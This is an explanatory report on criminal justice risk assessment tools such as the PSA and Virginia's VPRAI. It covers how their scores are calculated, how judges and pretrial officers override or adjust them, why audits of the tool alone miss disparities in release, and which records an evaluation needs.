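# How interfaces, override rules and staff training shape what criminal justice risk tools do

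## What does a risk tool produce, and who handles it before a decision?

Criminal justice risk tools use statistics to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A tool takes in facts about the person, mostly age and criminal record, and returns a score, which may be a number, a probability or a level such as low, moderate or high. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) traces the practice at American parole boards back to the 1920s. By 2020, every US state used a tool somewhere in its criminal justice system, according to a survey cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

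Officials consult these tools at several points. After an arrest, a judge sets the terms of release before trial, which in the United States often include money bail. At sentencing, a judge may consider the risk of further offences. Parole boards decide whether to release prisoners before their sentences end, and probation and parole agencies decide how closely to supervise people. In nearly all of these settings, a human still makes the decision.

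The pretrial decision often takes a few minutes, but even a few days in jail can cost a person a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

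### From booking to the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example to follow through the process because its whole formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created it in 2013, and an initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now supports the agencies that use it. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah run it statewide.

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting and book him into jail. He has a pending trespassing case and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a hearing eight months ago.

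A staff member now looks up the man's record. This is often a pretrial officer, an agency employee who gathers facts about arrested people for the judge, though some counties give the job to a probation department, a sheriff's office or a nonprofit contractor. The officer searches the criminal history databases and answers questions on nine factors. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts the officer to administrative records of adult cases, so nothing the man says about himself counts. If the state or national database is down, the officer should not complete the assessment.

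Software then does the sums. APPR (2022) strictly prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error. Each answer carries a whole number of points, and the points feed three separate predictions: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. With the weights in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the man's record works out like this (a dash means that the factor does not enter that prediction):

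| Factor | Answer | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent (extra point if also 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
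| Missed court in the past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| **Score** | | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

(For missed court and violent arrest, any prior conviction earns a single point, whether it was a misdemeanor, a felony or both.)

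Small changes in the inputs move these scores quite a bit. If the man were a year older, his new-arrest score would be 4 instead of 5. If the trespassing case were in another state and the record did not show whether it was still open, staff would leave the charge out under the scoring manual, and the new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3. If the police had booked him for a fight in the shop, on a charge included in the county's list of violent offences, he would have four points on the violence scale and receive the flag. The arithmetic is automatic, but somebody still has to read the records and settle the doubtful entries. Some agencies save time by having software pull the answers from their databases, though APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that a faulty data connection can produce wrong scores and potentially harmful release decisions.

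The weights come from past cases. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, researchers assembled 1.5 million records from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half of them. In the rest, the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. A person in jail cannot miss court, so the scores are based only on people whom earlier judges had released. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the formula does not include race, ethnicity or geography.

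After the scoring, the software produces a report with the three scores and the answers on the nine factors. The report also suggests release conditions from a decision matrix, a table that local officials write to turn scores into proposed actions. It goes to the judge and, in most places, to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The judge usually has other material, such as the police report, the strength of the evidence and the man's work and family ties, and may hear from the victim. The judge can then order anything the law allows, from release on recognizance (release with no money to pay, now or later) to detention until trial.

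Between March 2011 and mid-2013, Kentucky used a more personal version of this sequence, with an earlier tool of its own. As Albright describes it, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant in jail, scored a checklist, and presented the case to a judge by phone within 24 hours of booking. The judge heard the risk level (low, moderate or high) but not the points. On the checklist's twelve questions, which McKay reproduces, the hypothetical shoplifter would get 7 points for the pending case, 2 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing, for a moderate score of 11. The checklist also added 2 points if the defendant had no verified local address that he had held for at least a year, and 1 if he had no verified means of support. If the officer could verify neither, the total would be 14, the lowest score in the high band, and the judge would hear "high" instead of "moderate".

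### Predictions, recommendations and overrides

A judge may receive a prediction or a recommendation, and the two are easily confused. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, which can be checked against later events. A recommendation is a proposed action, such as releasing a defendant without money bail. People have to choose a rule to turn predictions into recommendations, and Albright stresses that many different rules are compatible with the same predictions. Kentucky's legislature chose one in June 2011, when it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk but left the formula for the score unchanged.

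An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or from the risk level the tool assigned. In Kentucky, an override took the judge almost no effort. Judges had to give a reason by law, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* firmly separates the PSA, which does not recommend release or detention, from the matrix, which local officials write. That accurately describes the formula, but the judge gets a single report that combines the national formula's output with one county's policy.

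Albright sorts the possible arrangements by how much they rely on the tool:

1. The judge has no tool.
2. The judge receives a score, with no direction on how to act on it. Kentucky was here before June 2011.
3. The judge receives a score and a recommendation, and remains free to override. Kentucky was here afterwards, and so is a court that uses the PSA with a decision matrix.
4. A rule turns the score into the outcome, and the judge has no say.

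Much confusion about whether these tools "work" comes from comparing different pairs of arrangements on this list. Albright reports the best-known result in their favour, a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which letting an algorithm make the bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. The simulation compares having no tool with having a rule that decides. Courts that adopt a tool normally move to the second or third arrangement, and the simulation doesn't predict the results of either.

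### How good are the predictions?

Most risk tools are much simpler than the term "artificial intelligence" suggests, though public debate tends to treat them as AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on AI and judges, that most instruments in use rest on classical statistics. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. Sources disagree about COMPAS, a commercial tool that has attracted much of the controversy. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to an ordinary additive regression. The company publishes too little about the tool to settle the disagreement.

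More elaborate models might not help much. Machine learning does best with rich data that has complex patterns, such as images or text, whereas a risk tool uses a short list of facts about age, criminal record and charges. Simulations comparing newer methods with older ones on crime data have given mixed results.

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. At 0.64, a tool ranks roughly one such pair in three the wrong way round. These results are clearly better than chance, but they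 fall far short of reliably predicting what a given person will do. The AUC also measures only ranking. It does not measure calibration, which is whether about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. Very few validation studies report calibration.

Even a much higher AUC would leave most of the practical questions about a risk tool unanswered. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research into three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than judges do unaided, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a tool might predict better than judges in a direct comparison but have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

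### A machine-learning forecast at a parole board

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working case of advanced machine learning in this field, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. Berk's evaluation of it addressed the third of their questions. The model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes. For each prisoner, it forecast one of three outcomes: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no arrest. Board members also saw a reliability rating of low, medium or high, based on how consistently the model produced the same forecast for that prisoner.

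While the system was coming into service, from July to December 2012, some forecasts were not ready by the date of the prisoner's interview. The study used those cases as its comparison group. The two groups looked similar on most measures. The one large difference was that 54% of the prisoners with a timely forecast had a marker for a violent conviction, compared with 34% of the others. Berk therefore analysed prisoners with and without the marker separately.

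Among 14,283 prisoners up for their first review, the board paroled 62% when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. Berk doubts that the gap means much, and sees no evidence that the overall pattern of releases changed. The parole rate did drop sizeably in two groups, both made up of prisoners for whom the model forecast an arrest for a violent crime. Among those with no violence marker and a highly reliable forecast, the board paroled 54% when the forecast came too late and 39% when it came in time. Among those with the marker, the rate fell from 61% to 43% when the forecast was of medium reliability, but barely changed when reliability was high (40% and 41%). In every other group, the rate changed by no more than five percentage points. The board already had other risk scores and a thick file on each prisoner, so it probably already knew much of what the forecasts could add.

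Berk also tried to estimate how many decisions the forecasts had altered, by training a model of the board's behaviour and applying it to the cases without forecasts. The model's predictions differed from the board's decisions in 17% of the grants of parole and 48% of the denials. Berk cautions against taking these figures literally. Together they come to about 29% of cases, and models of this kind misclassified around 30% of the board's actual decisions, so model error alone could produce that many reversals.

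The results on rearrest are more striking. Berk compared people released in 2011 and 2012 with people released in 2013, followed each for two years and allowed for a steady trend over time. Once the forecasts were in use, the odds of an arrest for a nonviolent crime, relative to no arrest, fell from about 0.48 to 0.39, or 0.81 times their earlier level. The odds for violent crime, which were only about 0.05, fell to 0.66 times their earlier level. Forecasts that barely changed the overall pattern of releases seem unlikely to have caused all of this. Berk raises this concern himself and concedes that other changes in parole practice around the same date may have inflated the estimates. The study is encouraging, but it only weakly supports the claim that machine learning improves parole.

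### The interface and the training as part of the tool

The Partnership on AI's 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* was an early attempt to treat the people who work with a tool as part of the system. The Partnership, a nonprofit coalition of companies, civil society groups and research laboratories, set out ten requirements that it thought jurisdictions should meet before using these tools any further, and judged them largely unmet. Three concern what it called the human-computer interface, a term it used broadly to cover both how people enter information into a tool and how they interpret its output.

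One of the three is that users must be able to understand a prediction and how the tool reached it. The Partnership gives the example of a five-point scale, where a judge may naturally assume that level 1 means a risk of 0 to 20%, level 2 a risk of 21 to 40%, and so on. But with the Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool, which has five levels, only 35% of defendants at the highest level failed to appear or had a new arrest before trial. A judge who took level 5 to mean near-certain failure would badly overestimate the risk, even if there were no fault in the underlying statistics.

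The Partnership also wanted every prediction to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A 60% chance of reoffending is much less informative if the plausible range is 30 to 90% than if it is 55 to 65%.

The remaining requirement is training for two groups. Clerks and pretrial staff need to learn how to code a person's data correctly, because inconsistent entry undermines the prediction. Judges and lawyers need to learn what the levels mean, how often the tool errs and how to challenge a classification. The Partnership was concerned here about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should change the decision. It also acknowledged the opposite habit of disregarding the output, and quoted a former prosecutor who gave little weight to the scores and preferred to look at what people had done.

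The Partnership based these requirements on consultation with experts and a reading of the literature, and ran no trials of its own. It acknowledged this gap and called for research on how judges respond to different displays and which forms of training would help.

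## How can one tool produce different policies?

Two courts can use the same tool, with the same weights and the same decision matrix, and release very different numbers of people. What matters to an arrested person is the implemented policy, which is the pattern of decisions that results once the tool, the staff, the display, the rules and the judge have all acted. For a pretrial court, the simplest summary of that policy is the release rate:

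*release rate = the sum, over all recommendations, of (share of cases that receive the recommendation) × (share of those cases that end in release)*

Agency staff enter the answers and local officials write the matrix, so together they largely determine how many cases receive each recommendation. Judges then decide which of those cases end in release, and their decisions depend partly on factors such as how the report displays the score, how much effort an override takes, and the criticism that might follow a bad outcome.

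In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends release for 700 of 1,000 defendants and detention for the other 300. Judges in each of three courts override 10% of all recommendations, or 100 cases.

| | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommendations reversed, out of 700 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Detention recommendations reversed, out of 300 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Release rate after a release recommendation | 86% | 100% | 93% |
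| Release rate after a detention recommendation | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| **People released** | 600 | 800 | 700 |

All three courts could truthfully report an adherence rate of 90%, even though Court A jails twice as many people as Court B. Readers can learn little from an override rate unless they also know whether the overrides were toward jail or release.

The release rate can also mislead. Court C released exactly as many people as the tool recommended, but its judges went against the recommendation for 100 defendants. Compared with following the tool, these overrides will lead to fewer people missing court if the judges had good reasons for them, and more if the judges were reacting to something irrelevant.

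The policy can also change even if the judges behave as before. Suppose that officers in Court B's county stop verifying addresses, and 50 people who would have received a release recommendation now receive a detention recommendation. If the judges still follow every release recommendation and reverse a third of the detention recommendations, the court releases 767 people instead of 800. In practice, the judges might notice that some of the new detention cases look mild and reverse more of them, so the two parts of the formula aren't independent. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that 90% of defendants in Kentucky received a recommendation of immediate release without money bail, but the rate of such release rose only to 35% before declining again. Even at that peak, judges followed at most 39% of the release recommendations.

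### Equal scores, unequal release rates

Now suppose the 1,000 defendants belong to two groups of 500 with the same mix of scores, so the tool recommends release for 350 people in each. The judges never reverse a detention recommendation, but they reverse 10% of the release recommendations in one group and 30% in the other. The court then releases 315 people from the first group (63%) and 245 from the second (49%). Anyone who tested the tool alone would find no disparity, because its output is the same for both groups. The court's overall override rate of 14% would not reveal the gap either, even if the court also reported that every override was towards detention.

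The gap does not prove that the judges are biased, because they may know things about the cases that the tool leaves out, and those things may differ between the groups. But the gap is still part of the court's policy, and auditing the tool would not reveal it.

Two groups can have different release rates even if every judge treats them alike. If most of one group lives in the county of Court A, which releases a smaller share of defendants, and most of the other lives in Court B's county, the first group will have a lower release rate across the state. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites pretrial research that found differences by county and by defendants' race after courts adopted a tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

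Judges can also undo a fairness guarantee by moving the cut-off. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, consider a developer who promises that the racial gap in treatment will stay below some figure if a court uses the tool's thresholds for low, moderate and high risk. In an invented example, 30% of each of two racial groups are at high risk, so a court that detains only those defendants releases 70% of both groups. In the first group, 20% are at moderate risk and 50% at low risk. In the second, 40% are at moderate risk and 30% at low risk. A cautious judge who also detains everyone at moderate risk releases 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. This gap appears even though the judge treats defendants at the same risk level identically and the developer's arithmetic was correct.

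Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. A tool predicts missed hearings or arrests, but people judge the system's fairness by the court's decision to release, set bail or detain.

In an experiment by Green and Chen, people introduced a racial disparity when using a risk model that would have passed the usual tests. The model was well calibrated, did not use race as an input, and had an AUC of 0.67, making it about as accurate as the tools in use. Each of 554 online participants estimated the risk of 25 past defendants from short profiles that included race, and a randomly chosen group also saw the model's predictions. The predictions pulled participants towards higher estimates 25.9% more strongly when the defendant was Black, and participants were 36.4% more likely to go above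 the model's figure for Black defendants. The participants were laypeople making forecasts, so the effects may differ in size for judges making decisions.

### What an audit of the tool leaves out

Validating a tool means comparing its scores with what the people it scored went on to do. A fairness audit usually repeats that comparison for each group. Neither measures what judges did with the scores.

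ProPublica journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that created the tool, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, a tool cannot in general equalise both error rates and the meaning of a high score when groups are rearrested at different rates. But neither side's figures could show whether the scores had led judges to jail more Black defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) finds that most later research also left out the effect on judges' decisions.

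An audit of the tool can mislead, because a tool with a clean audit can be part of a discriminatory policy, and a flawed tool does little harm in a court where everyone ignores it. Validation is still worth doing, because an agency can do it on past cases before anyone relies on the scores, whereas nobody can observe how judges will respond to a tool until they have it. But validation shows less than agencies often suppose. The same problem arises outside bail and outside the United States. In England and Wales, prison staff can change the security category that a digital tool suggests for a new prisoner, and *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) calls for evaluating the whole system as well as each tool.

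### Can a developer plan for selective overrides?

In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) tried to work out which tools would be safe however judges used them. In their model, a decision-maker follows the tool for some kinds of people and decides as before for the rest. A developer can estimate the unaided decisions from past cases but cannot know in advance for which people the decision-maker will follow the tool. They measure fairness by equality of opportunity, which in bail decisions means that, among people who would return to court and commit no crime if released, each group has the same chance of release.

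Suppose a judge without a tool releases 60% of such people in one group and 70% in the other. A tool that recommends release for 80% of both groups is fair in isolation. But if the judge follows it only for the group already released more often, the release rates become 60% and 80%, and the gap doubles. A tool that recommends release for 65% of both groups cannot widen the gap, whichever group the judge follows it for.

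Ge and colleagues prove a general version. A tool can never widen the gap, under any pattern of compliance, exactly when it meets these conditions:

- The gap in the tool's own recommendations is no larger than the gap in the judge's unaided decisions.
- For every type of defendant in the worse-off group, the tool recommends release at least as often as the judge would grant it.
- For every type of defendant in the better-off group, the tool recommends release no more often than the judge would grant it.

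If the judge's decisions are already perfectly fair, only a tool that copies them will meet these conditions. Sometimes no tool can meet the conditions, be fair in isolation and be more accurate than the judge all at once. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that an accurate tool that meets the conditions may be preferable even if it fails a conventional fairness test. In simulations with sentencing data from Virginia, a tool designed this way did well on both accuracy and fairness across 170 judges whose compliance habits differed widely.

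The last condition rules out any tool that recommends more releases than judges now grant in the better-off group, so a bail reform tool meant to reduce detention for everyone would fail it. Yet the 80% tool in the example would free more harmless people in both groups if judges always followed it. The theorem doesn't settle whether to accept the risk that they won't, which is a policy choice. The model also assumes that judges' decisions match the tool's recommendation, their own unaided choice or something in between, so it leaves out a judge who reacts to a score by becoming harsher than either.

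### What records does an evaluation need?

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a good data set. Imai and colleagues report that court employees calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so the split was effectively random. For 1,891 first hearings, the researchers had the scores and the recommendation, whether the judge saw them, the bail decision and what the person did afterwards.

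Higher scores went with harsher bail decisions even in the odd-numbered cases, where the judge never saw the score. This is to be expected, since a judge and the PSA both look at criminal history. A judge who had never heard of the tool would match many of its recommendations. Even a very high adherence rate is therefore weak evidence that the tool influenced anyone, and early results from this trial showed little overall effect on decisions.

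Most agencies will never run a trial, but they could keep most of the same records:

| Record | Use in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| The answer on each factor, with later corrections | Finding out whether data entry changed the score |
| The score, the recommendation and the version of the matrix | Separating a change of policy from a change in who is arrested |
| Any change staff made to the recommendation | Separating officers' overrides from judges' overrides |
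| Whether the judge saw the report before deciding | Excluding cases that the tool could not have influenced |
| The judge, and how the court assigned the case | Comparing judges who heard similar cases |
| The order, any bail amount and the date of actual release | Measuring detention as well as decisions |
| The direction of an override and the reason for it | Studying why judges depart from recommendations |
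| Race, sex and age | Comparing groups, even where the tool ignores these facts |
| Missed hearings and new arrests, with dates | Checking what happened after release |

The date of actual release is easy to overlook. Keith White could not pay his bail in Kentucky, but a database that recorded only the release order might count him as eligible for release the whole time he was in jail.

Official lists of performance measures have had gaps in their coverage of detention. *Measuring for Results in Pretrial Services* (Kunkel and White, 2014) set out eight measures for Virginia's pretrial agencies. It sensibly measured staff recommendations separately from the court's agreement with them. But its three outcome measures, such as the share of defendants who attended every hearing, covered only defendants under pretrial supervision. It put the pretrial detention rate on a list of future measures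 because the state could not yet measure it. A court could therefore improve its results on the outcome measures by jailing everyone it had doubts about, and the extra detention would not appear. According to the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, Arnold Ventures recommends that courts using the PSA track the three outcomes it predicts. The institute mentions the adherence rate and the average length of detention only as further measures that may be useful. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Performance Measures* is better because it lists the release rate among the outcomes.

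Kunkel and White recommend that agencies report most measures on everyone whose case closed in a given quarter, because those figures are available quickly. But a quarter's closed cases can include people who entered the system before a new override rule and people who entered after it. To evaluate the rule, an agency should group people by the date they entered, even though the results will take longer.

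An agency reviewing its overrides will always lack some of the evidence. Court B's 100 overrides were towards release, so the agency can check whether those people came back to court. Court A's 100 were towards detention, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Because of this gap, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selective label problem, the agency will mostly catch mistaken releases. A common shortcut is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, but this fails if judges detained them for good reasons that are absent from the data. A better method is to compare judges in courts that assign cases at random. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain, and their later conduct shows whether the strict judges were right. Even then, the agency has no data on how people would behave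 on release if every judge would have jailed them.

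## What do agency staff change before a judge sees the result?

Pretrial officers make most of the entries in a court's risk database, often after a jail interview that no judge or lawyer attended. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied this stage by interviewing 74 people involved in it. The first 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency used the same tool, software and state manual, so these could not explain differences between agencies. Most of the Virginians were pretrial officers or supervisors, from 22 of the state's 35 agencies. The rest included 16 public defenders, a state official and a judge. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers, watch bail hearings and see two jails.

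Interviews can uncover practices that databases don't record, though they can't show how common those practices are. Even a rare practice could affect many people in Virginia, where agencies completed 42,270 pretrial investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

The state's own tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), adds up points for eight factors and converts the total into a level from 1 to 6. Six of the factors come from the charge and the person's record. The other two, employment and history of drug abuse, depend largely on an interview. A decision matrix called the Praxis then combines the level with the type of charge and recommends release or detention.

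### Interviews that never happen

In Virginia, a defendant who is not interviewed gets no VPRAI score, and the pretrial officer depends on jail staff to bring the defendant to a secure room. Officers in one jurisdiction told Riley that jail staff sometimes did not offer the interview. The officers suspected jail staff of reporting that defendants had declined, to avoid the trouble of arranging it. At other times, jail staff asked whether the defendant wanted to talk to the pretrial agency but did not explain what the interview was for. One manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that little would change, partly because the sheriff's office was too far from the jail for supervisors to watch daily operations. All of this comes from pretrial staff, and jail staff might describe it differently.

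A missing score can count against the defendant. A public defender told Riley that courts hold it against clients when a note says they didn't cooperate, even though refusing to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with whether someone will return to court. Officers can also decide that someone is too drunk or hostile to interview, and a prosecutor may later cite that as grounds for detention.

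These cases would be hard to find afterwards, because an analyst would see only that the defendant declined an interview. The tool's manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), gives officers a list of reasons for not completing an investigation: the defendant's behaviour, incapacity from drugs or alcohol, a declined interview, release on bond before the interview, and "other". The list has no entry for a jail that never offered the interview, and the officer may not know that this is what happened.

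### Same question, different answers

After an interview, the officer turns the conversation into points. The department's manual counts defendants as employed if they worked regularly for at least 20 hours a week, and gives the same credit to full-time students, primary caregivers and retired people. One officer told Riley about the 20-hour rule and said he didn't care whether the job was on the books, because he thought the question was really about how people structured their time. During a later visit, a colleague of his told Riley that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count.

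Unemployment adds only one point, but that point can change the recommendation from release to detention. Suppose police book a man on a firearm charge. He has a pending case (2 points) and an earlier conviction (2 points), and he works 25 hours a week in a restaurant kitchen. An officer who counts people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week gives him 4 points, which puts him at level 2, and the Praxis recommends release with weekly supervision meetings. An officer who requires 30 hours adds the point for unemployment. His total of 5 puts him at level 3, and the Praxis recommends detention.

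Most defendants are not this close to a cut-off. For violent felonies and firearm charges, the recommendation changes from release to detention between 4 and 5 points. For violent misdemeanors it changes between 8 and 9 points, and for the other charges the Praxis covers, between 10 and 11. Elsewhere on the scale, an extra point changes at most the level of supervision.

The drug question is worth two points and leaves more room for judgement. The manual's examples, as Riley quotes them, include drug treatment "in the past", with no limit on how far back an officer should look. One officer relied on hard evidence such as drug counselling, convictions and failed tests. An officer in another jurisdiction relied entirely on her conversations with defendants, and said "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict. The December 2021 manual is narrower in some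 respects. It excludes alcohol and marijuana, and a record counts as evidence of drug abuse only if it has more than one drug conviction. But the manual still sets no time limit. An officer who reads both questions strictly could give a defendant three more points than a lenient colleague would, which is enough to raise anyone below the top level by at least one level.

Tools that need no interview have some of the same problems. One factor in the PSA is prior violent convictions, and somebody has to decide which local offences are violent. A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that some counties in her state received finished PSA scores from the state, others received the answers on each factor, and others worked from raw data with little guidance. The state agency had told counties to use the software's fields however made most sense to them.

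Vague definitions also make it easier to manipulate the inputs. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was on the borderline between the two recommendations, "I will go back and play with it". The officer would change the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. Usually it did not, which fits the small number of cut-offs in the Praxis. When it did, the officer kept the favourable answer only if it seemed legitimate. Virginia's software made this easy to try because it calculated the risk level and filled in the recommendation before the officer created the report.

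The rules do not clearly forbid an officer from trying both answers before filing the report. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) urges caution about changing a completed assessment and generally limits changes to correcting errors about the facts at the time of arrest, but it does not address this practice. The definition is so loose that either answer might be defensible. But an officer who chooses the answer after seeing its effect is personally deciding what to recommend, and the judge receives that decision as the tool's output.

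### Overrides on the screen and around it

Virginia also lets officers openly disagree with the tool. The software shows the Praxis recommendation, and below it the officer selects release, detention or no recommendation. If the officer's choice differs from the tool's, the officer must enter a reason, and the court receives a written justification. The department's 2018 guidance requires officers to follow their agency's own policy on overrides and advises that a supervisor approve each one. Staff asked the department for criteria that every agency could use, but it replied that overrides should be individual decisions.

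The state caps overrides at 15%. The department's documents apply this cap to each agency, whose recommendations must match the Praxis at least 85% of the time, although Riley describes it as a limit on officers. In an agency with ten officers who handle 100 cases each, one officer could override every recommendation and the agency would still match the Praxis in 90% of cases if the others overrode none. The state did question one officer in Riley's study about his frequent overrides, but it never sanctioned him. The cap is also the same for harsher and more lenient overrides, so an agency could use its whole allowance to recommend detention.

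Officers can easily get round the cap. The next screen has a box for mitigating and aggravating considerations, where an officer can argue against the tool's recommendation while leaving it in place, without adding to the override count. The manual invites such notes. One of its sample entries is that a defendant has no history of drug abuse but a long history of alcohol abuse, which is deliberately excluded from the scoring. Officers can also avoid the cap by changing a borderline answer, because the software compares their choice with the recommendation produced by the final answers.

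Riley found that staff at agencies with no formal override policy used other means. One interviewee described a head of pretrial services who got on well with the local judges, partly because she brought cake to their meetings. She had also arranged for the court's papers to include narratives by her supervisors, which the interviewee considered unscientific.

A note to the judge can be useful. The manual's other sample entry points out that a defendant's criminal history is 20 years old, which the VPRAI score does not show and a judge might well want to know. The judge can also recognise a note as somebody's opinion and discount it, but cannot see when staff have changed an input.

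Virginia's software compares the judge's order with the officer's recommendation, not the tool's. If the Praxis recommends release, the officer changes this to detention and the judge denies bail, the software marks the court's decision as consistent with the recommendation. It also treats a secured bond as release, whether or not the defendant can pay it. Under the 2018 guidance, when an agency revises its recommendation for a later bond hearing, staff overwrite the earlier recommendation and decision. An evaluator who wanted to know how often judges followed the tool would have to reconstruct this from other fields, and the first decision might be gone.

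### Why do officers override?

Some officers do not override the tool's result. One told Riley that a tool gives the best results when staff apply it faithfully, and that nobody should override it. Officers who did override results gave several kinds of reasons.

Several officers thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, whatever the tool recommended. One described a daily heroin user with no home, job, friends or family, and expected that release would end in another arrest or in death. She had added the defendant's own safety as a goal, which doesn't necessarily mean she disputed the tool's prediction. Riley notes that another officer with the same concern might recommend release with drug counselling.

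Other officers distrusted the tool on unusual charges. One described a person whose first arrest was for arson. The tool recommended release, but the officer thought the lack of a prior record left too little information to judge the risk. The officer kept the recommendation and added a plan that the defendant would have to follow with a local services board. This was a fairly mild response, and the officer had reason to be uncertain, since a tool is based on fewer examples of rare kinds of cases.

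Fear of blame is harder to defend as a reason for recommending jail. One officer never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offences because of "the optics", while acknowledging that they often had no record. Another recommended no bond on rape charges so that nobody could later blame pretrial services for a release, and said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". The defendant is then released only if the judge goes against the advice of pretrial staff, and the judge has the same reason to avoid blame. One agency dealt with blame by adding a disclaimer to each report, after prosecutors had made officers feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations. The disclaimer explained that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

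The fear has some basis. San Francisco's pretrial staff admitted a serious scoring error in a 2017 letter to the courts (Lee, *Letter offers window into mistaken release*, 2017). A man had allegedly taken part in a killing five days after his release, and the staff believed a correct score would have kept him in custody. According to ABC7 News, the error was one wrong answer about whether he had served an earlier sentence. The mistake would probably never have made the news if it had kept a harmless person in jail.

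State law can also conflict with the tool's recommendation. In 2018, Virginia agencies told the department that they were reluctant to follow release recommendations when a statute presumed detention. The department replied that the Praxis did not account for the presumption, and suggested that agencies work with local officials on wording to acknowledge it.

### Which overrides can anyone see?

Riley classifies the ways in which officers intervene by four attributes, which seemed to influence how officers chose among them. Applied to the practices in Virginia, they look roughly like this:

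| Attribute | Formal override | Note in the considerations box | Re-entered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formality:** do rules or conventions govern it? | Yes, state and agency policy | Yes, loosely, through the manual | No |
| **Traceability:** does a record link it to an officer? | Yes, with a reason | Yes | Hard to trace once the officer saves the final answer |
| **Observability:** who can see it? | The judge and lawyers | The judge and lawyers | Usually only the officer |
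| **Enforceability:** does it break an explicit rule? | Only if the agency exceeds 15% or the officer ignores agency policy | No | Only if the answer is clearly false |

The 15% cap therefore restricts the form of disagreement that is easiest to see and review. An officer under pressure to override less could write more notes, which the judge can read, or adjust answers, which nobody would notice. Riley did not measure whether Virginia's cap had this effect. An agency could look for it by checking whether unusually many of an officer's scores fall just below the cut-offs.

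Riley acknowledges that the four attributes leave out motive and direction. The same scheme could describe overrides by probation officers, who also depart from the levels that tools assign.

### Scoring from a central office

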